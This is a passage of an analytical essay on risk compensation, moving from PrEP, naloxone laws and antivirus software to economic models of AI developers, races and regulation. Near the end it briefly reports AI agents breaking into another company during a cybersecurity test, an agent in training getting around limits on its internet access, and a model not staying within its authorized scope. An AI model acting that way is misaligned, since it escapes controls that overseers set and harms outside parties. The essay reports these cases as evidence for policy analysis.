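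That last detail may explain part of the disagreement. An analysis that gives more weight to later laws could find little change in deaths without contradicting the result for the early states. Many of the later laws also took effect while illegally made fentanyl, a far more potent opioid, was spreading across the country, reaching some regions sooner than others. If it arrived in a state at about the same time as a naloxone law, deaths would rise and the law would look worse than it was. Doleac and Mukherjee found suggestive evidence that easier access to naloxone increased fentanyl use, but the overlap in timing makes the two explanations hard to separate.

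In the most direct challenge, *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) argues that the pair used incorrect dates for the laws, relied on Google search data that nobody can verify, and made errors in their statistical tests. Wrong dates are a serious problem for this method because the date determines which months count as "before" and "after". If a researcher dates a law a year late, the first year of its effects becomes part of the baseline.

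Alexeev corrected these problems and used a triple-difference design, which adds a further comparison to remove trends unrelated to the law. He found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids and concluded that the claim that naloxone encourages riskier use has no empirical support. His reanalysis covers admissions, so it doesn't show that the laws reduced deaths.

The case for a large offset is therefore weak, but the laws' effect on deaths remains uncertain. This is partly because the laws reduce danger much less than naloxone does in a single overdose, since somebody still has to have naloxone and be there to give it. If a law makes each use of opioids 10% less likely to kill, an 11% increase in use cancels the benefit. An increase that small would be easy to miss in a survey of drug users, whereas the sevenfold increase needed to cancel the benefit in the PrEP example would be obvious.

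Even Doleac and Mukherjee do not conclude that states should restrict naloxone. They say it has a clear role in reducing harm but may do little to reduce deaths without other measures.

### Antivirus software and careless clicking

The evidence from computer security is limited. Kearney and Kruger, in *Theorising on risk homeostasis in the context of information security behaviour*, called the subject under-explored. A few studies have tested for risk compensation since then, but none is comparable to the PrEP trial.

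For *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, Jardine (2020) surveyed 1,072 people and found that those who used commercial antivirus software were more likely than others to report a security incident in the past year. The gap was smaller among people who had used the software for longer, and disappeared after about five years of use. Jardine interprets this as a form of risk homeostasis, in which new protection first makes people overconfident and later makes little difference. He also found that people who considered risky email habits dangerous reported fewer incidents, but only if they did not use the software.

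Antivirus users may also report more incidents because people often buy the software just after an attack, and because it tells them about infections that other people never notice. Jardine adjusted for both, but a survey allows only rough adjustments. He also relied on people's own reports of incidents and did not observe whether anyone clicked on more suspicious links. The survey makes overconfidence plausible, but it is not good evidence that antivirus software makes people less safe.

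Laboratory work suggests that reduced vigilance offsets part of the benefit of better security. In one experiment, people had to keep checking a computer system for intruders. They monitored it less well after its security improved, but the loss was smaller than the gain from the extra security. The task resembles the work of a company's security staff more than ordinary browsing, though the participants were not protecting a real company.

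*Risk homeostasis in information security* (Renaud and Warkentin, 2017) explains why better tests are difficult. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to real attacks, and volunteers take fake ones less seriously. In an experiment by Egelman and Schechter, people ignored security warnings because any damage would be to the researcher's laptop. In an office, an employee who becomes more careful may only be obeying a new rule.

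They also doubt that much security software would provoke compensation. Hedlund, in the road safety lecture mentioned in the previous section, argued that people adjust their behavior to a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they gain something by changing, and they are free to change. Antivirus software, like an airbag, mostly works out of sight, and a spam filter may delete dangerous messages that the user never knew existed. Users are therefore less likely to notice these protections than drivers are to notice better brakes.

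Renaud and Warkentin suggest testing whether people click on more links if they know their email provider looks for scams, or back up their files less often after antivirus software has caught an attack. One could compare two firms, only one of which has a better email filter, and count how many employees fall for scams in each. But the firms would need similar staff, rules and training, which is hard to arrange. Researchers can also monitor people's own laptops, as one project did with 50 people for four months. That project was designed to find out who got infected and how well antivirus software worked, so it does not settle whether the software made anyone careless.

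Cyber insurance pays for the damage from an attack without making the attack less likely to succeed, so an insured firm has less reason to spend money on prevention. But an insurer can refuse to cover firms that don't back up their data or install updates, which could leave insured firms better protected than uninsured ones. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

The closest evidence in Renaud and Warkentin's paper comes from a study by Ruoti and colleagues, in which participants were more willing to use credit cards online because they knew the bank would refund fraudulent charges. This is risk compensation, but it may be a good thing. The refund lets people shop online when they would otherwise have been too nervous, and the bank has a strong reason to detect fraud because it pays for it. The study provides little evidence about whether an insured hospital delays its software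 updates.

### Who bears the added risk

In most of these cases, the person who becomes less careful is also the first to suffer. A PrEP user who stops using condoms may catch syphilis, and someone who takes a larger dose of heroin may die despite the naloxone in the house. A computer user who opens a suspicious attachment may lose their own files. This gives them a reason to limit the extra risk they take.

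Some of the harm still reaches other people. The PrEP user can pass syphilis to a partner who never chose to rely on PrEP. A careless employee can let an attacker into the whole company's network. If Doleac and Mukherjee are right about theft, the victims were harmed by a change in drug use that did not benefit them.

Protecting one person can also protect others. A man who avoids HIV cannot pass it on, and McCormack and colleagues note that their figure of 13 men treated for each infection prevented does not count the later infections avoided this way. PrEP therefore lowers the risk of HIV for a user's partners, though it may raise their risk of chlamydia.

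Researchers have measured these wider effects less well because they usually recruit and follow the people who receive the protection. For example, some studies suggest that women who know circumcision helps protect men from HIV may worry less about the virus and use condoms less, even though the operation does not directly protect women. If their partners already have HIV, these women could be at greater risk, and a trial that tests only the men would not detect it. This gap matters for AI because most of the people harmed by a dangerous release would have had no part in the decision.

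## When can better protection make a catastrophe more likely?

A well-informed person can rationally respond to a safety improvement by taking on enough extra risk to more than cancel it. The economist Philip Trammell showed this in 2024 with a simple model of an AI developer. Up to a point, each improvement in safety leads the developer to deploy so much more capability that a catastrophe becomes more likely. Most of the offsets that researchers have measured on roads and in health are well below 100%, meaning that people gave back only part of the safety gain.

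### Trammell's model

The model has one developer, who makes one decision. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely people use it. C = 0 is the most it can deploy with no risk of catastrophe. Safety, S, comes from other people's work, and the developer knows its level before choosing C. The system then either kills everyone or does no harm. The probability that everyone survives is

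survival = exp(−C/S)

so it falls with capability and rises with safety.

If everyone survives, the developer's utility is C + k. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each unit of C is worth 1. The constant k is the value of life without the technology compared with a catastrophe, which counts as 0. Most people would put k well above zero. The developer therefore maximizes

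exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer adds capability until the two rates are equal, which happens at

C = S − k

If S is less than k, even a little capability isn't worth the risk, and C stays at 0. Otherwise, putting this choice into the survival formula gives

survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

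As S grows, k/S shrinks and survival falls towards 1/e, or about 37%.

Suppose k = 1. At S = 1, the developer deploys nothing beyond the harmless level, and survival is certain. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is 61%. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the probability falls to 47%.

Doubling safety from 2 to 4 halves the danger of each unit of capability. If the developer also doubled its capability, from 1 to 2, survival would stay at 61%. But the developer wants to double C + k, from 2 to 4, and since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. The value of life without the technology, k, is half of what the developer stands to lose at C = 1 and only a quarter at C = 3, so it gives the developer less reason to be cautious.

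If the developer had left capability at 1, the improvement would have cut the chance of a catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Because the developer raises capability, the chance instead rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%. The developer's own expected utility still rises from 1.2 to 1.9, but other people may not be better off. For someone who shares the risks and benefits but values life without the technology at 5, expected utility would fall from 5 at S = 1 to 3.6 at S = 2.

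If k is 0, survival is 37% at every level of safety and the offset is 100%. More safety raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer thinks life without AI is worse than the catastrophe. This strange result depends on assuming that more capability is always worth having.

### When more capability stops being useful

Suppose instead that the developer gains nothing from capability above 3. It still chooses a capability of S − k while that is below 3, but once safety reaches 4, it has all the capability it wants.

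| Safety (S) | Capability with no limit | Survival | Capability with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 43% | 3 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the limit, survival falls until S = 4 and then rises, because further safety no longer leads to more capability. Survival doesn't get back to its S = 2 level until S = 6, and it never quite returns to 100%.

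Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying safe enough to become common, and so led to more accidents. Once people were flying regularly, further improvements greatly reduced the risk per flight. Airlines had little reason to offset that gain by flying more recklessly, since doing so would only make tickets slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes.

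However, the early increase in the example is in the total number of crashes, while the later decrease is in crashes per flight. A plane crash also kills only the people on one plane, so society could learn from the early accidents. An AI catastrophe of the kind in the model would leave nobody to learn from it.

Trammell concludes that an offset above 100% is likely when two conditions hold together:

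- Life without the technology is better than the catastrophe, so k is positive.
- Fear of the catastrophe is holding deployment far below the level the developer would choose if safety were no concern.

Trammell applies this reasoning to heroin. People use it much less than alcohol, presumably because it is much more dangerous. Trammell suspects that if heroin were made as safe as alcohol, more people would eventually use it than now drink, and it would kill more people than alcohol does now. Nobody can test this, but it illustrates how large the suppressed demand for a dangerous product might be. The reasoning also fits the large offsets in NASCAR, where drivers can nearly always gain from extra speed.

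Trammell doesn't think offsets usually exceed 100%. The condition about fear often isn't met, because people may already be using a technology about as much as they want to. Even when both conditions hold, developers take time to build and deploy more capable systems, and the risk is lower until they do.

Better protection can weaken AI developers' restraint only if they are holding back now, which may not be the case. If they are already deploying everything they can, the public keeps the safety benefit of better protection.

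### Misjudged safety

In Trammell's model, a developer who knows the exact odds can still respond to better protection by taking enough extra risk to make a catastrophe more likely. Correcting overconfidence, which people often use to explain risk compensation, therefore wouldn't always remove the problem.

Overestimating safety by a constant factor makes the catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't change the direction in which better protection moves the risk. Suppose the developer always thinks S is twice its true value. With k = 1, it chooses C = 3 when the true S is 2 and C = 7 when the true S is 4, so the chance of survival falls from 22% to 17%. An unbiased developer would take less risk at both levels, but its chance of survival would also fall as S rose.

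What matters more is whether the developer misjudges the improvement. Let true safety rise from 2 to 4, starting from a correct estimate.

| New safety level, as the developer sees it | Capability chosen | True survival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (notices no change) | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 2 | 61% |
| 4 (correct) | 3 | 47% |
| 6 | 5 | 29% |

Survival was 61% before the improvement. A developer that notices only half of the improvement therefore takes on enough extra risk to cancel the gain exactly, while one that notices none of it keeps the full gain. This agrees with the road studies, where drivers seem to compensate most for improvements they can feel. An announcement that exaggerates how well a new defense works could cause more harm than the defense prevents.

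### How much depends on the assumptions

The backfire result does not require the main model's formula for survival. Trammell also tries survival = 1 − C²/S, with k = 0. The developer chooses C = √(S/3), and survival is two-thirds at every level of safety, which is again an offset of 100%. If k is 1, the same method gives 80% survival at S = 5 and 75% at S = 16, so better safety still lowers survival, but by much less than in the main model. Because the size of the effect depends on the formula, its size in the main model is not a prediction about AI.

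In both formulas, safety improvements are most valuable at high capability. Extra safety adds nothing at C = 0, where survival is already certain, but adds a lot at higher C. Safety work therefore lets the developer have more capability for the same risk. An improvement that protected people only from fairly weak systems would instead give the developer a reason to stay with such a system, because moving to a stronger one would mean losing the protection.

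Better protection can also increase harm when a released model contributes to many smaller crimes rather than one all-or-nothing catastrophe. Suppose a model with capability C produces benefits of 4C and total harm of C²/S, where S is the strength of defenses. A developer that counts all the benefits and harms will choose C = 2S. Doubling S from 1 to 2 then raises the benefit from 8 to 16 and the harm from 4 to 8, even though the stronger defenses halve the harm at any given level of capability. Net benefit also doubles, from 4 to 8, so the extra harm may be worth accepting in this case.

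That example assumes the developer cares about harm to other people. In Trammell's model, the developer has to care about a catastrophe because it would kill the developer's own staff too. But when criminals use an AI model against strangers, the developer may bear little of the harm. A developer that cared nothing about such harm would already have deployed as much as it wanted, so better defenses wouldn't change its behavior and the public would get their full benefit. A somewhat responsible developer can therefore offset more of the benefit than a reckless one, although the reckless one does more harm at every level of defense.

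A developer could also respond to better outside protection by doing less safety work itself. Trammell calls this crowding out and excludes it to isolate the effect of capability. If S included both outside defenses and the developer's own safeguards, a rise in one could lead to a fall in the other, and total safety would improve by less than the defenders expected.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a related argument that doesn't require anyone to accept more risk. A safety measure could postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is powerful enough for the failure to be catastrophic. Similarly, a climber who is bound to fall eventually may get higher with chalk on her hands, which makes the fall worse. The argument applies only if failure is inevitable and the delay doesn't give people time to build better protection.

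Trammell's developer chooses once, but would reach the same result by building gradually. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop for good. The danger comes from development, so it ends when they stop. A firm working alone should stop when the proportional growth in its profits no longer exceeds the rate of disaster. If its profit at technology level x is 1 + x and the rate of disaster is 1/S, it stops at x = S − 1. Trammell's model gives the same answer and the same probabilities of survival when k = 1.

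Fudenberg and Koh then add a rival firm. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, they take the technology at least as far as a lone firm would, and sometimes further. If they find out too slowly, in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

### Rival states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states racing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. Waiting gives a state a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest of three knowledge levels can win without any risk.

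Stafford and colleagues set each state's loss from a disaster at 1. Its loss if the other state wins the race is smaller, and they call this enmity. Two friendly states have low enmity because neither would mind much if the other won.

One example uses the paper's numerical settings, with two states level with each other and enmity at 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster on each attempt, and the most powerful version has a 22% chance. Both states can then settle for the weaker version, and the race has about a 9% chance of ending in disaster.

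Now suppose safety research cuts the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 19%. Each state would gain by switching to it, whatever the other does, so both switch. The chance of disaster rises to about 20%. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start.

When one state is ahead, Stafford and colleagues find two such jumps. If the powerful version's risk falls below about 20%, the states will use it once they are level, and if it falls below about 17%, both will use it straight away. Further improvements are purely beneficial, because neither state can become less cautious.

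Rivalry makes the dangerous version tempting, and in this model higher enmity never makes disaster less likely. But higher enmity does make safety research more likely to help. Bitter rivals will use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer doesn't change their choice. Friendlier rivals have been holding back, and a modest improvement in safety can tempt them to use it. This is another form of Trammell's condition about fear.

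A state that has fallen behind can be especially dangerous if it badly wants to win and its technology is good enough to give it a chance, because it may gamble on a version it barely understands. Catching up can then make disaster less likely, since the state can get the same performance more safely. But if it is too far behind to have a real chance, or doesn't mind losing, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

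Stafford and colleagues found the same two patterns when they added more states, and when a disaster harmed mainly the state that caused it. Where several outcomes are possible, they report the one with the lowest risk, but real rivals might coordinate less well. They also assume that the speed of research is fixed and that losing is always better than a disaster. A government that feared defeat as much as annihilation would have even less reason for restraint.

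### Rival firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a wide range of intellectual work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down, which reduces its chance of building AGI first.

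When more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the finished technology is more likely to be catastrophic. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of success has become negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

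For example, suppose the winner gains 10 from success, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. A firm that tries alone expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so all the firms would prefer that nobody tried. But if a rival is going to try anyway, a firm that stays out expects −20. If joining gives it an even chance of winning and doesn't change the risk, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16 by joining.

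This study doesn't directly test what happens when society becomes better defended. Its closest result is that giving every firm more resources always speeds up development, but makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. Extra resources can therefore add to the danger in a crowded industry, even if a more cautious industry would spend part of them on safety.

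*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race that even the prospect of an enormous catastrophe doesn't slow. Every competitor faces the same catastrophe whoever deploys first, so the potential loss doesn't affect anyone's decision about when to deploy. If that were right, defenses that made the catastrophe smaller wouldn't speed up the race either, and society would keep the benefit. For better defenses to backfire as Trammell describes, a developer must be afraid enough to hold back and must believe that holding back will help.

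*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model of whether rivals can restrain each other. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold rises steadily, representing progress in safety research or in the preparedness of institutions. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If the firms advance only as fast as the threshold, there is no risk. Fudenberg and Koh call this pacing.

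Take one of the cases their model covers, in which the risk is the same however far a firm is above the threshold. Let full speed be 1 and let the threshold rise at half that speed. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. The results then depend on the rate of disaster:

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
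- Between 0.5 and 1, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 1, racing at full speed regardless is no longer a stable strategy, but pacing is.

Cutting the rate of disaster by a third could replace a safe outcome with a very dangerous one. Suppose better defenses lower the rate from 0.6 to 0.4. The firms could pace indefinitely without any risk at the higher rate, but at the lower rate each would do better by racing than by pacing. Once they race, the chance of a disaster within one unit of time is about 33%.

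Faster safety progress, however, makes pacing easier to sustain. If the safety threshold rises at 0.7 of full speed instead of half, the firms can sustain pacing whenever the rate of disaster is at least 0.3, so a rate of 0.4 is high enough. They earn more while staying safe, so racing offers a smaller advantage. Making it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold has the opposite effect, because it rewards the firm that does so.

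Each firm also needs to see what the other is doing. If a firm can develop an AI system in secret for long enough before deploying it, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, and pacing may break down. The model leaves out any concern the firms have for the rest of society, and such concern would make pacing easier to sustain.

None of these papers measures how strong the incentives are in the real industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate their size by distinguishing among a firm's impatience, the harm it imposes on others, and its wish to beat its rivals. These incentives call for different remedies. For instance, a rule that made firms pay for the harm they cause would not stop them from competing for first place.

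### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulation is another form of protection that can backfire, even if nobody deploys a more capable system. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The regulator announces a minimum safety level. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety and performance, the specialist adds its own investment, and they share the revenue.

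If the minimum applies only to the specialist and is fairly weak, the finished product can be less safe than with no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach the minimum anyway, so it does less of the work itself.

Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings the developer and the specialist 2 units of revenue each, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company earns 4 − 1 = 3. Then the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.8 units. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.8, because the specialist would still make a small profit. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, while the product's safety falls from 2 units to 1.8.

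A weaker minimum of 1 unit would change nothing, because the developer would earn more by contributing as usual. In the model, a minimum backfires only when it is no higher than the level the market would have reached without it. It never backfires when it applies only to the general-purpose developer.

A stronger rule on both companies can make everyone better off. In the example, the regulator could require 2 units from the developer and 4 in the finished product. Each company would then add 2 units and earn 8 − 4 = 4, instead of 3. Neither would add this much voluntarily, because it would bear the whole cost of its extra work but receive only half the revenue. Under the rule, each company knows that the other will contribute.

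Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in a broad class of cases. In these cases, costs rise with the square of investment, and companies would invest in both safety and performance even without regulation. Laufer and colleagues assume that a specialist builds on the developer's safety work, but in practice further training can damage it.

Free-riding drives this result. The closest parallel for societal defenses is crowding out. If a government required every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders, an AI developer might spend less on preventing its model from helping with weapons. The parallel is loose because screening doesn't guarantee any particular level of overall safety.

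### When a threshold sets the limit

The developer in Trammell's model is free to choose C. A binding threshold removes that freedom, so better protection no longer makes a catastrophe more likely. If a regulator keeps C at 1 or below and k = 1, survival rises from 61% at S = 2 to 78% at S = 4 and 90% at S = 10. The developer would like to deploy more but can't, so the public keeps the entire gain in survival and forgoes the benefits of more capable systems.

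The threshold has to be binding before safety improves. If the limit were 3 when safety was 2, it would have no effect, because the developer would choose a capability of 1. When safety rose to 4, the developer would move up to the limit and survival would fall to 47%. Only later improvements in safety would raise survival, as in the version where capability above 3 is useless. A threshold far above what developers currently want to release therefore doesn't prevent the first and most damaging part of their response.

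If the regulator raises the threshold as safety improves, the effect on survival depends on how fast the threshold rises. A constant-risk rule that began at C = 1 and S = 2 would allow C = 2 at S = 4, so survival would stay at 61% despite the improvement in safety. Survival would still be higher than if the developer chose C, because the developer would raise it to 3.

It also matters who sets the threshold. If the developer writes its own and can revise it, the threshold may only state the C it has chosen. A more cautious regulator would do better, but might still let survival fall as defenses improve. Suppose it values life without the technology at 5, and capability above 3 is useless. It would allow nothing until S = 5, when survival is still certain. By S = 8 it would allow C = 3, and survival would be 69%. The regulator would accept this risk deliberately, because its expected utility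 would have risen from 5 to 5.5.

A capability threshold also controls only part of what Trammell means by C. A developer that can't release a more capable model could offer the permitted one to many more people, or publish its weights. It could also cut spending on its own safeguards as outside defenses improve. To keep the whole gain, the limit would have to cover how the developer releases and safeguards the model, as well as what the model can do.

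In a race, the threshold has to apply to rivals too. If neither state in the example from Stafford and colleagues could use the most powerful version, cutting its risk from 22% to 19% would change nothing, and any improvement to the weaker version would make disaster less likely. If only one state were limited, the other could still switch to the most powerful version. The Chicago researchers are a little more hopeful about acting alone, because in their model a firm that convincingly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well. But competitors may not believe a commitment to a threshold that the firm can raise whenever it judges that defenses have improved.

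## Would AI developers respond as drivers do?

Hedlund argued that people compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they gain something by changing their behavior, and they are free to change it. Better brakes meet all four conditions.

AI developers have a lot to gain from releasing their models more widely and considerable freedom to do so. But they may not notice that society has become better defended, and most of the harm from their models falls on other people.

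### Noticing better defenses

In 1938, Gibson and Crooks predicted that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. In the passage Vrolix quotes, they say that a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same margin relative to it. A developer can't learn the effect of DNA screening in this way. Biological attacks are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of whether the screening works. Cybercrime is common enough to give developers some feedback on defenses against it.

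A developer would therefore hear about most defenses through announcements, official reports and its own staff, any of which could mislead it. Vrolix reviews a model by Klebelsberg that separates how safe a road is from how safe people feel on it. Crashes fall if the road improves by more than drivers realize, but they can rise if drivers' confidence grows by more than the road improves. For instance, clearing the view at a junction may lead drivers to go through it so much faster that crashes increase.

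The equivalent for AI might be a law requiring every DNA manufacturer to screen its orders. If one manufacturer in ten ignores the law, a determined attacker can look for one that does. A developer that had read only the announcement would greatly overestimate the law's effect.

Developers will probably notice defenses sooner when they help to build them. Anthropic and OpenAI run programs that give defenders early access to models, so the two companies hear about progress in defense sooner than most people. They also have a reason to judge that progress generously, since the programs are their own.

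### Who bears the harm

A driver who goes faster because of better brakes risks being hurt in a crash, but when a criminal uses a released model against a hospital, the patients suffer and the developer still has the revenue. The developer would also be using up protection that others had paid for, such as the hospital's security or a government's vaccine stockpile.

Some of the harm can reach the developer indirectly, through lawsuits, lost customers or stricter laws. A developer that cares only about its own interests will respond to better defenses only if those defenses reduce these consequences.

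Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 units, benefit its users by 15 and cause 100 units of expected harm. The developer expects to pay for a fifth of the harm, or 20 units, so it keeps the model private. Better defenses then cut the harm to 40 and the developer's share to 8, so it releases the model. The developer gains 2 units and its users gain 15, but other people bear 32 units of harm that they would have avoided if the model had stayed private.

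A developer that expected to pay for only a twentieth of the harm would have released the model from the start, because its cost would have been 5. The defenses would then have reduced the harm from 100 to 40 without changing its decision. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep the model private even after the defenses improved, because 40 is more than it could earn.

Insurers call a related problem moral hazard. Vrolix explains that insured drivers may take less care because a crash would cost them less. A government that pays for disease surveillance gives AI developers something like insurance, but without charging them a premium or setting conditions.

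One reader of Trammell's model doubted that developers' interests are the main problem. The reader doubted that company researchers and outside safety researchers differ much in what they want from AI, since both groups tend to expect enormous benefits, and thought they mostly disagree about how large the danger is. Trammell thought their aims differed too, for example in how much they cared about future generations. If the reader is right, good evidence about defenses should bring the two groups closer together. Such evidence would do less to settle a disagreement over who should bear the risk.

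### Gains and freedom

Adler (2025), who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argues in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that developers who delay a release to test it more carefully may be overtaken by a less cautious rival. He points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model about four months after OpenAI had previewed it. When a lead lasts only a few months, even a short delay can use up much of it. Because developers are racing against rivals, they are more like NASCAR drivers than commuters.

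However, the most dangerous abilities are not necessarily the most profitable. Few customers need help breaking into a hardened browser, and Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to sell public versions of their models that refuse such requests. A developer may gain more from loosening a filter that blocks harmless requests by mistake, which it could do without changing its release threshold.

Vrolix describes how Orr broadened Peltzman's idea of "driving intensity" to include driving while tired or drunk, going out in bad weather, and letting teenagers drive or small children stand in the front seat. Someone who measured only speed would miss these responses, just as someone who watched only a developer's published thresholds could miss shorter tests, weaker filters or a larger number of users.

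Developers are also fairly free to change their behavior. Safety testing in the United States was entirely voluntary when Adler wrote in May 2025. Lawmakers have acted since then, but companies still mostly write their own thresholds. According to Adler, Anthropic had apparently reduced its security commitments just in time for the release of Claude Opus 4 to comply, at least nominally, with the company's own standards. He also wrote that some companies had not kept earlier promises to run especially rigorous tests.

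If companies loosen their rules even when defenses have not improved, better defenses would give them a more respectable reason to do so. But such loosening could also mean that the rules never constrained them much, in which case better defenses would change little.

### Are developers holding back?

In Trammell's model, developers respond strongly only if fear of a catastrophe is keeping deployment far below the level they would otherwise choose. When he published it in 2024, a reader objected that this didn't describe the industry, because developers seemed to be going nearly as fast as they could and perhaps always would.

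Trammell largely agreed about the present. He thought AI systems were not yet capable or dangerous enough for safety concerns to hold developers back much. But he thought this could well change once a system offered enormous benefits along with large risks.

AI developers showed clearer signs of restraint by 2026, most of them at OpenAI. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

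In September, an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused the training of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Later that month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In November, OpenAI announced that it would train its frontier models without live internet access.

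Anthropic, however, dropped its pledge in February to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Even so, Anthropic later released Fable 5 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests, accepting a less useful model for the sake of safety.

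These events suggest that the reader's objection is weaker than it was in 2024. OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release, which no company does if it is already going as fast as it can. But the pauses were short, and they were mainly a response to the danger that models would act on their own. Stronger network security might have ended them sooner, but better vaccines or DNA screening would not have.

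Defenses against criminals could lead developers to drop a narrower set of restraints: the filters on public models, the limits on who gets the unrestricted versions, and the decision to keep the weights private.

More restraint today makes later compensation more likely, because a developer that is holding something back has something to release when it feels safer. In the earlier example of the constant-risk rule, a model at capability step 3 caused 8 units of harm and one at step 5 caused 32, until new defenses stopped 75% of the harm. Three developers would respond to those defenses differently:

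| Developer | Harm before defenses | Harm after defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Has built only step 3, and releases it | 8 | 2 |
| Has built step 5, but releases only step 3 until defenses improve | 8 | 8 |
| Has built step 5, and releases it from the start | 32 | 8 |

Only the second developer gives back any of the gain, and it gives back all of it. That doesn't make its caution a mistake, because it caused a quarter of the third developer's harm before the defenses arrived and the same amount afterwards.

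A developer with a finished model in reserve could respond much faster than drivers do, releasing it within days of deciding that the world had become safe enough. A developer without one would have to build a better model first, so the public would enjoy the lower level of harm for longer.

Anthropic's change of policy complicates this reasoning. A company that will pause only when it is well ahead of its rivals is already less cautious, so it has less caution to give up as defenses improve. The public is then less likely to lose the benefit of those defenses, but only because it has already lost some of the protection the pledge offered.

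### The people who pay for defenses

Governments meet Hedlund's conditions better than developers do. A health ministry knows what it spends on disease surveillance, its own citizens suffer in an outbreak, and it can spend the money on something else. If AI companies persuaded the ministry that their safeguards were excellent, it might decide that surveillance was less urgent.

Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, suggests that the political benefit a government gets from its spending may also depend more on how safe people feel than on how safe they are. A government could therefore cut a defense that nobody sees, such as testing wastewater for viruses, while keeping one that reassures the public.

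The temptation to cut back depends on who benefits from the defense. In *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) explain that when one terrorist group threatens several countries, any country that weakens the group protects all of them. Each is therefore tempted to leave the work to the others. Disease surveillance has the same problem, because an early warning from one country helps the rest.

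A company that secures its own network may push attackers towards its neighbors. The neighbors then have more reason to spend on security, and Sandler warns that countries in this position can end up racing each other and spending too much. Shared defenses are therefore more likely to weaken when people feel safe than defenses that protect only their owner. A developer that raised its release threshold because of shared defenses would be relying on others to keep funding them.

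### Attackers who change targets

Attackers respond to better defenses too, often by choosing a different target. The best-known evidence comes from airports, which began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Before then, hijackings had averaged more than 16 per quarter worldwide.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied quarterly counts of several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds, so it can detect when one kind rises as another falls. They combined this with intervention analysis, which estimates how much each count shifted when a policy began.

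Sandler reports in his 2003 paper that the metal detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but also with almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. The detectors were also associated with fewer threats and fewer incidents involving diplomats, so these figures don't show that terrorism increased by 5 attacks per quarter overall. The method also can't easily separate the effect of the detectors from the effects of anything else that changed in early 1973.

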